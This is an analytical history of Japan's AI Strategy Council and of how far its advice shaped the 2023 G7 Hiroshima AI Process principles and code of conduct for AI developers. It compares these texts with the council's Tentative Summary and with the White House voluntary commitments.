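# Japan's AI Strategy Council and Japan's positions in the 2023 G7 Hiroshima AI Process

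## How the council and the Hiroshima AI Process began, April and May 2023

The Hiroshima AI Process is a series of talks on generative AI and other advanced AI systems among the G7 governments (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. The G7 leaders created it in May 2023 at their summit in Hiroshima, while Japan chaired the group. By December it had produced guiding principles, a voluntary Code of Conduct for developers and a wider policy framework.

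The AI Strategy Council (*AI Senryaku Kaigi*) is a panel of eight outside experts that began advising the Japanese government in May 2023. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs it. The council discussed what Japan should propose to the G7, but it is hard to establish how much of Japan's position came from those discussions. The government left part of the record unpublished, and officials had settled some of the main elements before the council first met.

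### What a G7 chair can do

The G7 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The chair passes to a different member each January, and that member's government sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and usually writes the first drafts. The group issues its texts by consensus, so a single member can block a sentence until the others soften it. The texts are non-binding political commitments, and each government decides what to do about them.

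The G7 members disagreed about AI law. In *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Hiroki Habuka contrasted the EU and Canada, which were preparing comprehensive and binding rules, with Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, which used guidance for particular sectors. The EU's draft AI Act sorted AI systems into four levels of risk according to their purpose. Social scoring by governments was classed as "unacceptable" and AI in critical infrastructure that could endanger lives as high-risk. Under a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency, an organization judges each system by how serious and how probable a harm would be.

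*AIを巡る主な論点* ("Main issues concerning AI"), a briefing paper from Japan's Cabinet Office, summarised other governments' responses to AI in May 2023. For the United States, it listed a set of principles for automated systems, planned guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI, and $140 million for seven research institutes. European regulators were already applying privacy law to ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority had temporarily banned it and France's was investigating complaints, so Japan needed wording that both the American and European governments could sign.

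### Japan's habit of soft law

Japan preferred soft law, meaning guidelines and codes that carry no legal penalty. 上河辺, in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト*, traces this preference to April 2016, when Japan's communications minister proposed guidelines for AI research and development to the other G7 ministers at Takamatsu. The communications ministry published draft guidelines for AI development in July 2017, expressly for international discussion. In March 2019, the government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI as common principles for all its ministries, and offered them to the G20, which Japan was chairing. The communications ministry published guidelines on the use of AI that August.

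By 2023, Japan was familiar with proposing a non-binding text as chair and letting the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) help advance it. Japan had some reason to think this method worked. In 2023, G7 ministers credited the discussion begun in 2016 with helping lead to the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which the G7 now treats as its common starting point.

### April: the white paper, the team and Takasaki

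In April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, the governing Liberal Democratic Party published an AI white paper calling for a new national AI strategy. The government took its first organisational step on 24 April, when the AI Strategy Team met for the first time. The team was a group of ministry officials under Hideki Murai, a special adviser to the prime minister. Nikkei Asia's *Japan to Test Drive Generative AI for Streamlining Bureaucracy* (2023) described the team's job as making administrative work more efficient with tools like ChatGPT while setting ground rules.

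The AI Strategy Team's first meeting lasted 25 minutes, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023). The team took up precautions for using generative AI, then examples of its use in ministries, and finally preparations for the G7. On the last item, the communications ministry explained where AI would fit into the coming meeting of digital ministers. It was late to do much more than that, because a draft of the ministers' joint statement already existed. The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun had described the draft four days earlier and reported that the ministers would adopt an action plan on AI, in an article Asia News Network carried as *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI* (2023).

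The ministers met at Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, on 29 and 30 April. Three Japanese ministers shared the chair: Taro Kono for digital affairs, Takeaki Matsumoto for communications and Yasutoshi Nishimura for industry. Reuters' *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023) reported their agreement that AI rules should be risk-based. They agreed on less than the term suggests. As Habuka observed for CSIS, the EU used it for its four-level classification and the Americans for case-by-case assessment, and the shared meaning may be little more than the ordinary principle that regulation should be necessary and proportionate.

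In the declaration issued at Takasaki, the ministers stressed the importance of interoperability, which here means arranging different countries' AI rules so that a company can meet them together without the rules being identical (G7, 2023). They accepted that approaches and policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", so the EU could continue legislating without Japan having to do the same. The annexed action plan was modest. Members would encourage wider participation in writing technical standards, hold a workshop on tools such as risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes, and work with the OECD and other international bodies on ways to measure trustworthy AI.

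The ministers also planned further G7 talks on generative AI, which they suggested could cover governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, disinformation including foreign information manipulation, and responsible use. They wanted analysis from the OECD and practical projects from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international initiative that the G7 had helped to launch in 2020. They had put all of this in writing by 30 April, before the AI Strategy Council existed.

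### The council's first meeting

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the council on 9 May, at a discussion with six people in their thirties and forties who worked on AI, as Jiji Press reported in *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023). The council met for forty minutes at his office two days later.

Four of the eight members on the Cabinet Office's official list (*AI 戦略会議 構成員名簿*) were academics: Matsuo; Yoshihiro Kawahara, also a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo; Arisa Ema, an associate professor at the same university's Institute for Future Initiatives; and Shinichi Yamaguchi, an associate professor at the International University of Japan's Center for Global Communications. Three ran companies: Hiroaki Kitano (Sony Research), Kunihiro Tanaka (Sakura Internet, a cloud and data-centre company) and Yohei Sadoshima (Cork, a creators' agency). Jun Okada was a lawyer at Mori Hamada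 & Matsumoto. Ministers and their deputies also attended, and Murai moderated. The list includes Kishida only for the first meeting.

Officials had set the starting point for the discussion with a briefing paper, which divided the subject into the use of AI, its risks and its development. Murai presented it, and the members then responded in turn. The minutes, Japan's Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), list their comments without names, so nobody can safely attribute a comment to a particular member, even when a remark about copyright or cloud computing fits that member's profession. The minutes also don't show which views had general support.

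Members expressed different views on regulation. One said it was increasingly unproductive to frame the debate as a choice between hard law and no law, and argued that well-judged binding rules against serious risks to human rights, security or democracy could help businesses by giving them more predictability. The same list includes the view that Japan should address the risks through international coordination and, as far as possible, soft law, after checking whether existing statutes were enough. A speaker also reported that much of the discussion at a World Economic Forum meeting on generative AI was about responsible development rather than hard regulation, though some participants wanted a pre-release approval step like the one for medicines.

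Much of the rest was about industry. Members heard that Japan should build a language model at least as large as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), partly because a country that could only observe other people's models from outside might write safety standards that held back its own technology. They also heard that Japan's trade deficit in information services was 4.7 trillion yen, and that cloud services alone could push it to nearly 10 trillion by 2030. There was also a complaint that Japan had little presence at the international meetings where the field's insiders talked.

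Of the published comments, the closest to the later G7 texts is a brief remark that Japan needed to establish development methods, principles or procedures that would ensure safety. The Code of Conduct did something similar five months later. But the remark was about what Japan should build up in research and development, and none of the published comments is a proposal for a G7 document.

Kishida spoke last and told the meeting that Japan, as chair of the G7, had to lead on common understanding and rule-making. He instructed the AI Strategy Team that the ministries, under Murai, were to work closely together and move quickly, in light of the day's discussion, to make the most of AI's potential and respond to its risks. He wanted the council's later discussions to be reflected in the government's main strategy documents and in international rule-making.

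The council had no power to make decisions. Its formal name, as given in the Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ制度研究会」の設置について（案）* (2024), places it among the government's expert councils on innovation policy. The rules for these councils date back to the Cabinet Office's *「イノベーション政策強化推進のための有識者会議」の設置について* (2018). Under these rules, each council investigates specialist matters for a government body that coordinates innovation strategy, and it meets in private unless its chair decides otherwise. The chair normally publishes the substance of the discussion but may withhold all or part of it, so gaps in the record do not necessarily mean that anything irregular happened.

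In 2025 the government set up a new expert panel under a law on AI. The minutes of a November meeting, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回） 議事概要* (2025), show that all eight members of the AI Strategy Council were on the new panel, with Matsuo again as chair.

### What the leaders asked for at Hiroshima

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May, starting eight days after the council's first meeting. Paragraph 38 of their communiqué, dated 20 May, created the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan's Cabinet Office reproduced the text in English and Japanese in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023). The leaders directed the relevant ministers to hold inclusive talks on generative AI in a G7 working group, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. They said the talks could cover governance, intellectual property including copyright, transparency, foreign information manipulation including disinformation, and responsible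 use.

Those are the five topics from Takasaki, in the same order. The only substantive change is that disinformation is now an example of foreign manipulation, whereas the ministers had listed foreign manipulation as an example of disinformation. The process therefore took its themes from a text the G7 had agreed before the council existed, so any contribution by the council must be in what Japan later said about those themes.

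The ministers at Takasaki had wanted "private sector-led" processes for technical standards, but the leaders at Hiroshima dropped those words. The leaders also added that work on AI standards should be "respectful of legally binding frameworks", and left "risk-based" out of the paragraph. The first two changes would have suited the EU, whose AI Act was on the way, though no published record shows who asked for them.

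The English text is ambiguous about the deadline. The leaders wanted the process established "for discussions on generative AI by the end of this year", so the deadline could apply to the discussions or to setting up the process. In the government's provisional Japanese translation, it applies to setting up the process. According to the official summary of the leaders' session on 19 May, which is clearer and fits what happened, ministers were to start discussions promptly and report results by the end of the year.

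The leaders asked for discussions, not for principles or a code. *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), a later account by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the purpose as considering international rules on generative AI. Kishida had been talking about rules since 11 May at the latest, so Japan already had that aim before the summit, even though the communiqué did not call for them.

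### Who negotiated

The communications ministry led the talks that followed. Its minister, Matsumoto, had already promised in written remarks at the council's first meeting to set up the forum agreed at Takasaki quickly and to lead the discussion there. The ministry established the working group on 30 May with the digital agency and the industry ministry. According to 上河辺, the group's members were the national representatives who had handled AI in the preparatory meetings for Takasaki, so Japan's counterparts had been working on these texts since before the council began.

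The foreign ministry handled the leaders' level of the G7, where a senior diplomat, or "sherpa", represents the prime minister in preparing summits. Nobody from that ministry is listed as present at the AI Strategy Team's first meeting. The minutes in the Cabinet Office's *第7回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023) show that one of its digital economy officials was attending by 12 June, so diplomats were by then meeting with the ministries responsible for AI at home. Advice from the eight experts had to pass through these officials to reach the G7.

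On 26 May, Japan announced that the working-level talks would open the following week (Komiya, 2023, *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week*). The council completed its first paper, the Tentative Summary, the same day.

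## From the council's advice to Japan's proposal, May to September 2023

### The Tentative Summary

The Tentative Summary mainly advised the Japanese government on how to handle the risks of generative AI, get more people using it and build more of it in Japan. Only a few passages concerned the G7. Japan's Cabinet Office published the AI Strategic Council's full text in Japanese and a short provisional translation titled *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*.

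The eight members put their names to the paper as experts, but they compiled it after intensive discussions with Murai's AI Strategy Team. The team's agenda for 22 May included both the results of the G7 summit and the council's forthcoming paper, according to its minutes, AI戦略チーム (2023). Yoichi Iida, whom records soon afterwards list as the communications ministry's special negotiator, attended as a presenter. Ideas from the G7 could therefore have reached the council's paper as easily as ideas from the paper could have reached the G7.

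Murai presented the draft to the council on 26 May. According to the council's minutes for that day, AI戦略会議 (2023), the members stayed on for two hours after the meeting without the officials, revised the wording and adopted the result. The members therefore decided the final text, although officials had done part of the drafting.

On international rules, the members argued that AI crosses borders so easily that no country can deal with its risks alone. They wanted Japan to lead the discussion through the Hiroshima AI Process and to contribute at the OECD, GPAI and the international standards body ISO. Like the G7 ministers at Takasaki, they wanted national rules to be interoperable. More distinctively, they suggested that Japan could offer the world its experience of disasters, including what to do when an AI system that many services depend on stops working.

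The members advised regulating AI first through existing laws and guidelines and considering further measures, which could include binding rules, where these fell short. They warned against excessive regulation and against reducing the debate to a choice between hard and soft law. They wanted rules predictable enough for businesses to plan around and flexible enough to change with the technology.

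They also wanted the government to sort risks and responses by role: developers, companies that provide services using AI, and users. Developers and providers should volunteer information, within existing law, on matters such as a model's training data and how it produced its answers. The government should consider pressing the main companies directly. When it revised its guidelines, it should look at third-party certification and audits, in coordination with other countries. They thought users mostly needed warnings about the risks and better AI literacy.

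The members thought new technical risks should be addressed with new technology, as they had been with spam filters for email and driver-assistance systems for cars. They hoped for software that removes a model's inappropriate answers, tools that detect AI-generated images and text, and ways of rating content by its origin.

The paper listed seven risks:

- leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data
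- easier and more sophisticated crime
- disinformation that destabilises society
- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- generative AI in schools, where pupils might use it for homework
- copyright infringement
- unemployment

The members added that not using AI was also risky. If Japan took no part in developing the technology, it might struggle to understand the dangers, its digital trade deficit could widen, and foreign suppliers might cut off their services. Japan's productivity could fall behind that of other countries if its companies and individuals were slow to adopt AI.

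The discussion on 26 May went further than the paper on some points, particularly transparency. One member thought it unrealistic to demand that companies publish all their algorithms, because of trade secrets and the danger of misuse. The member suggested learning from a Japanese law on digital platforms, which already required certain companies to disclose the main factors behind their rankings, but questioned how much a list of main factors would reveal about an AI model. The discussion also included an argument against starting with strong legal regulation, on the grounds that it would obstruct legitimate uses and push harmful ones out of sight.

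Several members submitted papers under their own names. In hers, which Japan's Cabinet Office also published, Arisa Ema recommended building on existing international principles and first asking whether generative AI raised any problem they didn't cover. She suggested that conversational systems made emotional manipulation and dependence on machines more prominent concerns. Neither is among the seven risks, so a member's idea could drop out before it reached the G7.

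Matsumoto, the communications minister, told the meeting that the council's discussions, including this paper, would be very important to Japan in leading the Hiroshima AI Process. The AI Strategy Team's minutes show that the paper was on its agenda three days later, on 29 May (AI戦略チーム, 2023). The G7 working group was due to hold its first meeting the next day.

### A second set of experts

The communications ministry had its own expert panels, which were older and larger than the council. Two of them, on the "AI network society" and on AI governance, met jointly online on 28 June with about three dozen members. The ministry's record of the meeting, 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議（第 24 回） ＡＩガバナンス検討会（第 20 回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2023), lists the surnames Ema and Matsuo among those attending, probably the two council members. Iida briefed the panels on the G7, and the ministry included the Tentative Summary in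 the meeting papers.

Unlike the council's minutes, this record names the speakers, and it shows officials and experts discussing negotiating tactics. Jitsuzumi, a panel member, said that Japan had only one vote, while France, Germany and Italy tended to move together and, with the EU, amounted to four. He suggested arranging for Japanese experts to talk to their counterparts during the negotiations. A Japanese draft would need to satisfy the European bloc, although nobody could literally outvote Japan in the G7.

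Takamura, a ministry official, said he expected the G7 to agree on broad ideas, the OECD to revise its principles, and Japan then to put them into practice through domestic guidelines. Those guidelines would be consistent with the international texts but might differ somewhat from American or European rules. Officials were drafting them while they negotiated, because it was hard to discuss principles without some idea of how a country might apply them. He also said that Japan had not given up on hard law, and cited the Tentative Summary's point about acting where existing law was inadequate.

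Some of the panel thought the Tentative Summary was too narrow. Nakagawa said the debate focused too much on ChatGPT, and that the council had written little about the conflicts that could follow when a company adapted a general model and the adapted model's output affected outsiders. Yamakawa noted that the summary left out the risk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, and asked how countries should respond if someone built it beyond their reach. Takamura replied that the immediate job was to produce something publishable quickly. Iida said the leaders had given the G7 a task on generative AI, and that wider questions would probably go back to the OECD.

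### Japan's stance and the meeting of 4 August

The AI Strategy Team met on 12 July to discuss, among other things, "Japan's stance" on the Hiroshima AI Process. Its minutes, AI戦略チーム's *第 9 回 AI 戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), record in a single sentence that the officials exchanged views on the stance and on how to proceed. The communications ministry also reported on the second G7 working group, and Iida attended as an observer. No council member was present (the Matsuo on the attendance list is a Cabinet Office official). Officials had therefore taken part in two rounds of G7 talks and discussed Japan's position before the council saw a draft.

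That happened on 4 August, at a forty-minute meeting that also covered Japan's capacity to develop AI. All eight members attended. One of the two papers on the Hiroshima AI Process was a schedule, which Japan's Cabinet Office published. It listed a ministers' meeting in about September, a consultation with outsiders at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto on 9 October and a final result by the end of the year. The other paper outlined the interim outcome that Japan wanted, and the government withheld it, as the council's rules allowed.

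The minutes of the August meeting, AI戦略会議 (2023), record that the Cabinet Office explained the plans and each member then gave an opinion, but they omit the opinions because the content was confidential. Only the ministers' opening remarks give an idea of the subject. Matsumoto wanted the experts' help identifying items that should become common principles. Sanae Takaichi, the minister for science and technology policy, mentioned that the American government had just obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies.

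The minutes record one relevant comment, under the other agenda item. A member called for research on AI governance to accompany research on AI itself, including on what the Hiroshima AI Process meant by "interoperability". The Japanese government had by then been promoting the idea for more than three months.

In its *Access Alert* (2023), the consultancy Access Partnership expected the interim report to contain a draft code of conduct covering companies' basic responsibilities, disclosure and "content management", and distinguishing between developing, providing and using AI. These details resemble the Tentative Summary, but they are weak evidence of what Japan proposed because the consultancy gave no source for them and the published schedule contains none of them.

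At the end of the meeting, Murai promised to draw up a Japanese proposal for the interim report in light of the members' opinions. He warned that negotiations with other countries might require flexibility, and said he would ask the members for their views from time to time. He also announced a new interministerial team for international AI strategy, which was to hold its first meeting immediately afterwards. He felt the meeting had left too little time for domestic rules, so he proposed discussing them informally with small groups of members over the summer.

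### What the G7 ministers agreed on 7 September

Matsumoto chaired an hour-long video meeting of the ministers on the evening of 7 September. In their statement (G7, 2023), they committed to guiding principles and a code of conduct for organizations developing advanced AI systems. The leaders at Hiroshima had asked only for discussions. The ministers also wanted a comprehensive policy framework, with principles for all AI actors, by the end of the year. They called the code for developers one of the most urgent priorities and left the principles for deployment and use until later.

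The statement lists ten items that the principles for developers "could include". The table sets them beside the nearest passages in the Tentative Summary.

| G7 ministers' draft item | Nearest passage in the Tentative Summary |
|---|---|
| Take safety measures and consider societal risks before deployment | Developers, providers and users assess risks themselves; nothing on doing so before release |
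| Find and reduce vulnerabilities after deployment | No direct equivalent |
| Report models' capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Disclosure, chiefly about data and how a model produces answers |
| Share information with other developers, governments, civil society and academia | Government gathers and circulates information on AI-assisted cyberattacks |
| Develop and disclose risk management plans and policies | Disclosure of how companies handle data |
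| Invest in security, including against insiders | Use of AI to improve security; nothing on insiders |
| Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI content | Detection software and ratings based on origin |
| Put research and investment into reducing risks | Support for research on risk-reducing technology |
| Give priority to AI for problems such as climate, health and education | AI as a tool for global problems, including climate change |
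| Advance international technical standards | Contribution to discussions at ISO |

The closest matches are on disclosure and identifying AI-generated content. Many people were recommending both in 2023, so a match doesn't show that the G7 got the idea from the council. The ten items omit certification and audits, which the council had wanted the government to study, and the council's argument about the risk of not using AI.

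The statement is closer to the Tentative Summary in its general approach. The ministers accepted that each jurisdiction could apply the principles through law, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a combination. This suited the council, which wanted to avoid having to choose between hard and soft law, but it also suited the EU and the United States, and the ministers at Takasaki had already accepted that approaches might vary.

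Much of the ministers' account of AI's risks came from the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), released the same day. The OECD had sent the G7 members a questionnaire about the opportunities and risks of generative AI, and used the answers to help structure the talks. The answers reflect views in the first half of 2023. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, told parliamentarians that disinformation ranked first among the risks (openparliament.ca). He then mentioned copyright, ranked privacy third, and ended with exaggerated bias and discrimination.

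The ministers listed transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety as examples of risks. Their examples of opportunities were higher productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. The council's seven risks also include disinformation, copyright and personal data, as well as unemployment and schools, which are not among the ministers' examples. Japan was one of the governments surveyed, so it may have passed some of the council's concerns to the OECD in its answers. But the leaders had also named disinformation and copyright as topics in May, and the other members had their own reasons to worry about them.

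Although disinformation topped the survey, none of the ten items for developers mentions it by name. The closest item is on watermarking. The ministers dealt with disinformation mainly by planning joint research on detecting it when it is AI-generated.

### The council's review on 8 September

The council met again the next day, and the communications ministry reported the G7 result to the seven members who attended. The G7 statement was already settled, so their comments in the September minutes, AI戦略会議 (2023), could influence only the code and the domestic guidelines.

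Most comments were complimentary. The most detailed suggestion was about transparency. One member objected to requiring companies to publish all their algorithms, because of the effect on competition and because it was unclear who could understand them. The member suggested that the government instead draw up a standard list of items for companies to disclose, perhaps a different one for each type of service or company. The same approach could apply to training data. Companies would know what to provide, readers could find what they needed, and the Japanese staff of a foreign company could show the list to their head office when asking for the information. The G7 item on reporting capabilities and limits contained no such list.

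Another comment was that AI built into products is harder to update than a website. If such a product killed someone, investigators would need to be able to trace which AI it contained and what had gone wrong. Others asked what would happen when companies failed to meet their responsibilities, and who would monitor a code of conduct.

One member, who had argued for involving many kinds of stakeholder, was delighted that the statement provided for this. This is the closest link in the minutes between a member's advice and the G7 text, but it is weak, because the leaders had asked for an inclusive process in May, and by 4 August the G7 members had agreed to a schedule that included the Kyoto consultation.

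Council members had other ways to reach the people involved. One member was in touch with the chair of GPAI and with people drafting the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and was arranging discussions with them in Kyoto. A record of the council's advice to the government would not show any influence through such contacts.

### Murai's account and the other channels

Murai closed the September meeting by saying that Japan had reached agreement with the other G7 countries, despite the shortage of time, on the outline of principles for developers and other matters. He said the agreement was based on the Japanese proposal that the council had discussed in August. His statement is the strongest on record linking the council to the G7 text, and it came from someone in a position to know.

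It doesn't quite match his statement on 4 August that the proposal was still to be written and would incorporate the members' opinions. By September he was describing the paper they had discussed as the proposal itself. He may have been speaking loosely, or the draft may have changed little after the meeting. Nobody outside the government can tell which without the August paper, the members' comments and the version Japan sent to its partners.

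Murai credited the council most strongly on 7 November, after the G7 leaders had welcomed the finished principles and code. According to that day's minutes, AI戦略会議 (2023), members praised the result, and he replied that it reflected their contributions, first in the Tentative Summary and then in their discussion of Japan's negotiating position. He was thanking unpaid or part-time advisers whose help he still wanted, and officials in that position tend to be generous with credit.

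Takaichi had opened the same meeting by crediting the ministries, especially communications and foreign affairs, for their efforts to get the principles and code agreed. Both accounts can be true, since diplomats can negotiate a text that experts have commented on, but Takaichi's is easier to check. Iida appears in the minutes of the summit briefing in May, the ministry's panels in June and the discussion of Japan's stance in July, and his ministry ran the G7 talks throughout. The OECD supplied the survey, and every other G7 member had to accept the wording. The council discussed a draft of Japan's position, but its published minutes do not identify any sentence that changed because a council member asked for it.

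## The principles and code for AI developers, October 2023

Japan presented the draft principles and code to outsiders on 9 October 2023 at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference on internet policy it was hosting in Kyoto. Kishida called for a balance between promoting generative AI and regulating it, according to *Internet Governance Forum 2023* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2023). He warned about fake images and disinformation, and recommended technology to confirm who originated a piece of information. He described the code for developers as urgent and promised to include views from outside the G7 so that poorer countries could also benefit from generative AI.

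Arisa Ema, one of the council's eight members, moderated the panel that followed. Junji Suzuki, the new communications minister, outlined the draft, and Ema then questioned the panellists on its main points. The captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Opening Session* (2023), a rough transcript, include several specific suggestions:

- Vint Cerf, a Google vice-president who chaired the forum's leadership panel, wanted developers to share where their training material came from and when their systems were likely to misbehave.
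- Denise Wong, a Singaporean official, wanted standardised information about each model, so that companies and users could judge its risks. A council member had proposed something similar a month earlier.
- Nick Clegg of Meta asked for transparency and for common ways to detect AI-generated images.
- Luciano Mazza, a Brazilian diplomat, wanted the G7 to count a wider gap between rich and poor countries as one of AI's risks.

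The panellists came from governments, companies, international organisations and academia. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate, was the only speaker from outside those groups. She gave a speech before the panel and called for an end to "surveillance for profit". Her demand does not appear in the Internet Governance Forum's summary, *IGF 2023 High Level Session V on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), or in the final G7 texts.

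Suzuki promised to try to reflect the panel's opinions, but little was left to decide. Asia News Network's *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (2023) reports, citing Yomiuri's sources, that G7 representatives met informally in Kyoto the same day and agreed in principle on an 11-item draft. Bloomberg had seen an 11-item draft three days earlier, so the item on data, privacy and intellectual property, which was missing from the ministers' September list, was in the draft before the Kyoto meeting.

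### Other advice from outside

The European Commission opened a public survey on 13 October (*International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, 2023) and gave respondents a week to reply. According to the law firm Wiggin, the survey asked for comments on each principle and asked which organisations the principles should cover, how to monitor compliance and whether anything was missing. Tim Davies of the campaign group Connected by Data proposed a twelfth principle, on involving affected communities in the governance and oversight of AI (Davies, *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*), but the G7 didn't add a twelfth.

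The Commission later said in a longer version of its press release, *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, that the survey had informed the principles. One visible change after the survey opened weakened the text. Wiggin's summary of the draft included "data input controls and audits", but the final heading has "data input measures" and neither final text contains the word "audit".

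Ema had also been advising the G7 under her own name. In September the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives published *Towards Responsible AI Deployment* (2023), which she developed with three outside experts. They sent a draft to people in industry, academia and government and held a feedback meeting on 3 August, the day before the council discussed the Japanese proposal. Officials could therefore have come across her ideas outside the council.

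The Tokyo group's main concern was how to divide responsibility among different actors. It distinguished eight kinds, with separate categories for data suppliers and those who adapt an existing model. It recommended settling responsibilities between companies by contract, monitoring those arrangements, and considering compensation schemes where nobody was clearly accountable. It added that interoperability didn't require one country to formally recognise another's procedures. The October texts allow countries to keep different rules, but they don't divide responsibilities among the actors or include a compensation scheme.

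### What the leaders adopted

On 30 October the leaders welcomed the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct and called on developers to commit to applying the code. Their statement, reproduced in the US government's records as *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), also provided for reviewing and updating both texts. Ministers were to finish the Comprehensive Policy Framework and a work plan by the end of the year, and to consult governments and others outside the G7. The leaders mentioned closing digital divides, Mazza's subject in Kyoto, but as a general aim rather than a duty for developers.

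The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* and *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* have almost the same introduction and the same 11 headings. The principles explain each item briefly, and the code adds detail.

**Testing and monitoring (items 1 and 2).** Developers should look for and reduce risks before release and throughout a system's life. They should use their own testers and independent outsiders, with methods such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They should try to keep datasets and development decisions traceable. After release, they should watch for misuse, incidents and new vulnerabilities. The code suggests bounties or prizes for outsiders who report problems.

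**Reporting, sharing and governance (items 3 to 5).** Developers should publish their systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. They should share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with other developers, governments, civil society and academics. They should adopt and disclose risk management policies, including privacy policies that cover what users type and what the system produces. Under the code, they should train staff to follow these policies.

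**Security and content authentication (items 6 and 7).** Developers should protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, against hackers and insiders. Where it is technically feasible, they should mark AI-generated content or record its origin, and try to provide tools for checking whether their system made a piece of content. The texts also encourage labeling AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one.

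Under items 8 to 10, developers should prioritize the research and global problems on the September list. They should also support digital literacy and help write international technical standards, including those for watermarking.

**Data and copyright (item 11).** Developers should manage the quality of their data to limit harmful bias, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Item 3 shows how the code builds on the principles:

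| Item 3 | Guiding Principles | Code of Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| When to report | At every significant new release | The same |
| What to include | "Meaningful information" | Also risk evaluations, including for human rights; capacities and limits; effects such as bias and loss of privacy; red-teaming results |
| Keeping it current | Not mentioned | Keep reports and instructions up to date |
| Who should understand it | Companies deploying the system, and users | The same |

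The principles are sometimes stricter than the code. Under item 11 of the principles, developers should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets", while in the code, transparency is only one of several measures they could take. But only the code mentions copyright or disinformation by name.

The code also lists seven kinds of risk to consider in testing:

- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
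- offensive cyber capabilities
- dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy or other law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction that could harm a whole city, field of activity or community

### What is voluntary

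The code is voluntary and contains no penalties. Most of its duties use the word "should", and some are weaker. For example, developers "are encouraged" to put copyright safeguards in place. The firmest passage for developers is in the introduction, where the G7 says they should not build or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. The G7 describes these systems as unacceptable, but it left others to decide what counts as a substantial risk.

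As in the September statement, each jurisdiction may implement the texts in its own way, and governments can later write more detailed or lasting rules. Developers should obey the laws that apply to them, so the code doesn't replace national rules on privacy or copyright.

### The council's advice beside the texts

The table compares the October texts with the Tentative Summary.

| Subject | Council's advice | October texts | Result |
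|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Volunteer information on training data and how models produce answers | Detailed public reports; a softer request on training data | Present |
| Outside testing or audit | Government to consider third-party certification and audits | Independent outside testing; no audits or certification | Weaker |
| Detecting and labelling AI content | Detection tools and ratings based on origin | Watermarks, records of origin and detection tools | Present |
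| Copyright | One of seven main risks | Safeguards encouraged, in the code only | Present |
| Disinformation | One of seven main risks | A risk to test for and research, in the code only; no item of its own | Weaker |
| Developers, providers and users | Sort risks and responses by role | One list, written for developers | Absent |

The last row reflects timing, since the ministers had postponed the principles for other AI actors until December. The council's advice in the audit row was about Japan's domestic guidelines, so that row isn't quite a defeat for the council either.

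The G7 texts include three of the six subjects and weaker forms of two more. That looks like a fair success for the council, but another document matches the G7 texts much more closely.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, two weeks before the council discussed Japan's proposal, seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), has eight commitments, each with a counterpart among the G7's 11 items. The only G7 items without a White House commitment of their own are those on governance policies, technical standards, and data and copyright.

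Much of the wording is the same too. The two documents share a run of 27 words about cyber capabilities, including that these can also be useful for defence. Both suggest "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who find flaws. Under both, a record of where content came from should identify the model but need not identify the user. The code mostly sets out what organisations "should" do, but it occasionally switches to what they "commit" to do, which fits a text adapted from a list of company promises better than guidance written from scratch.

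This weakens the case that the two closest matches in the table came from the council. The code adds four kinds of information to item 3, and all are in the White House commitment on public reporting: safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. Item 3 resembles the standard disclosure list that a council member suggested on 8 September, but most of that list was already in the White House commitment. The item on labelling also follows the American text closely. Even the code's support for educating students and workers about AI, which resembles the council's interest in AI literacy, has a close American equivalent.

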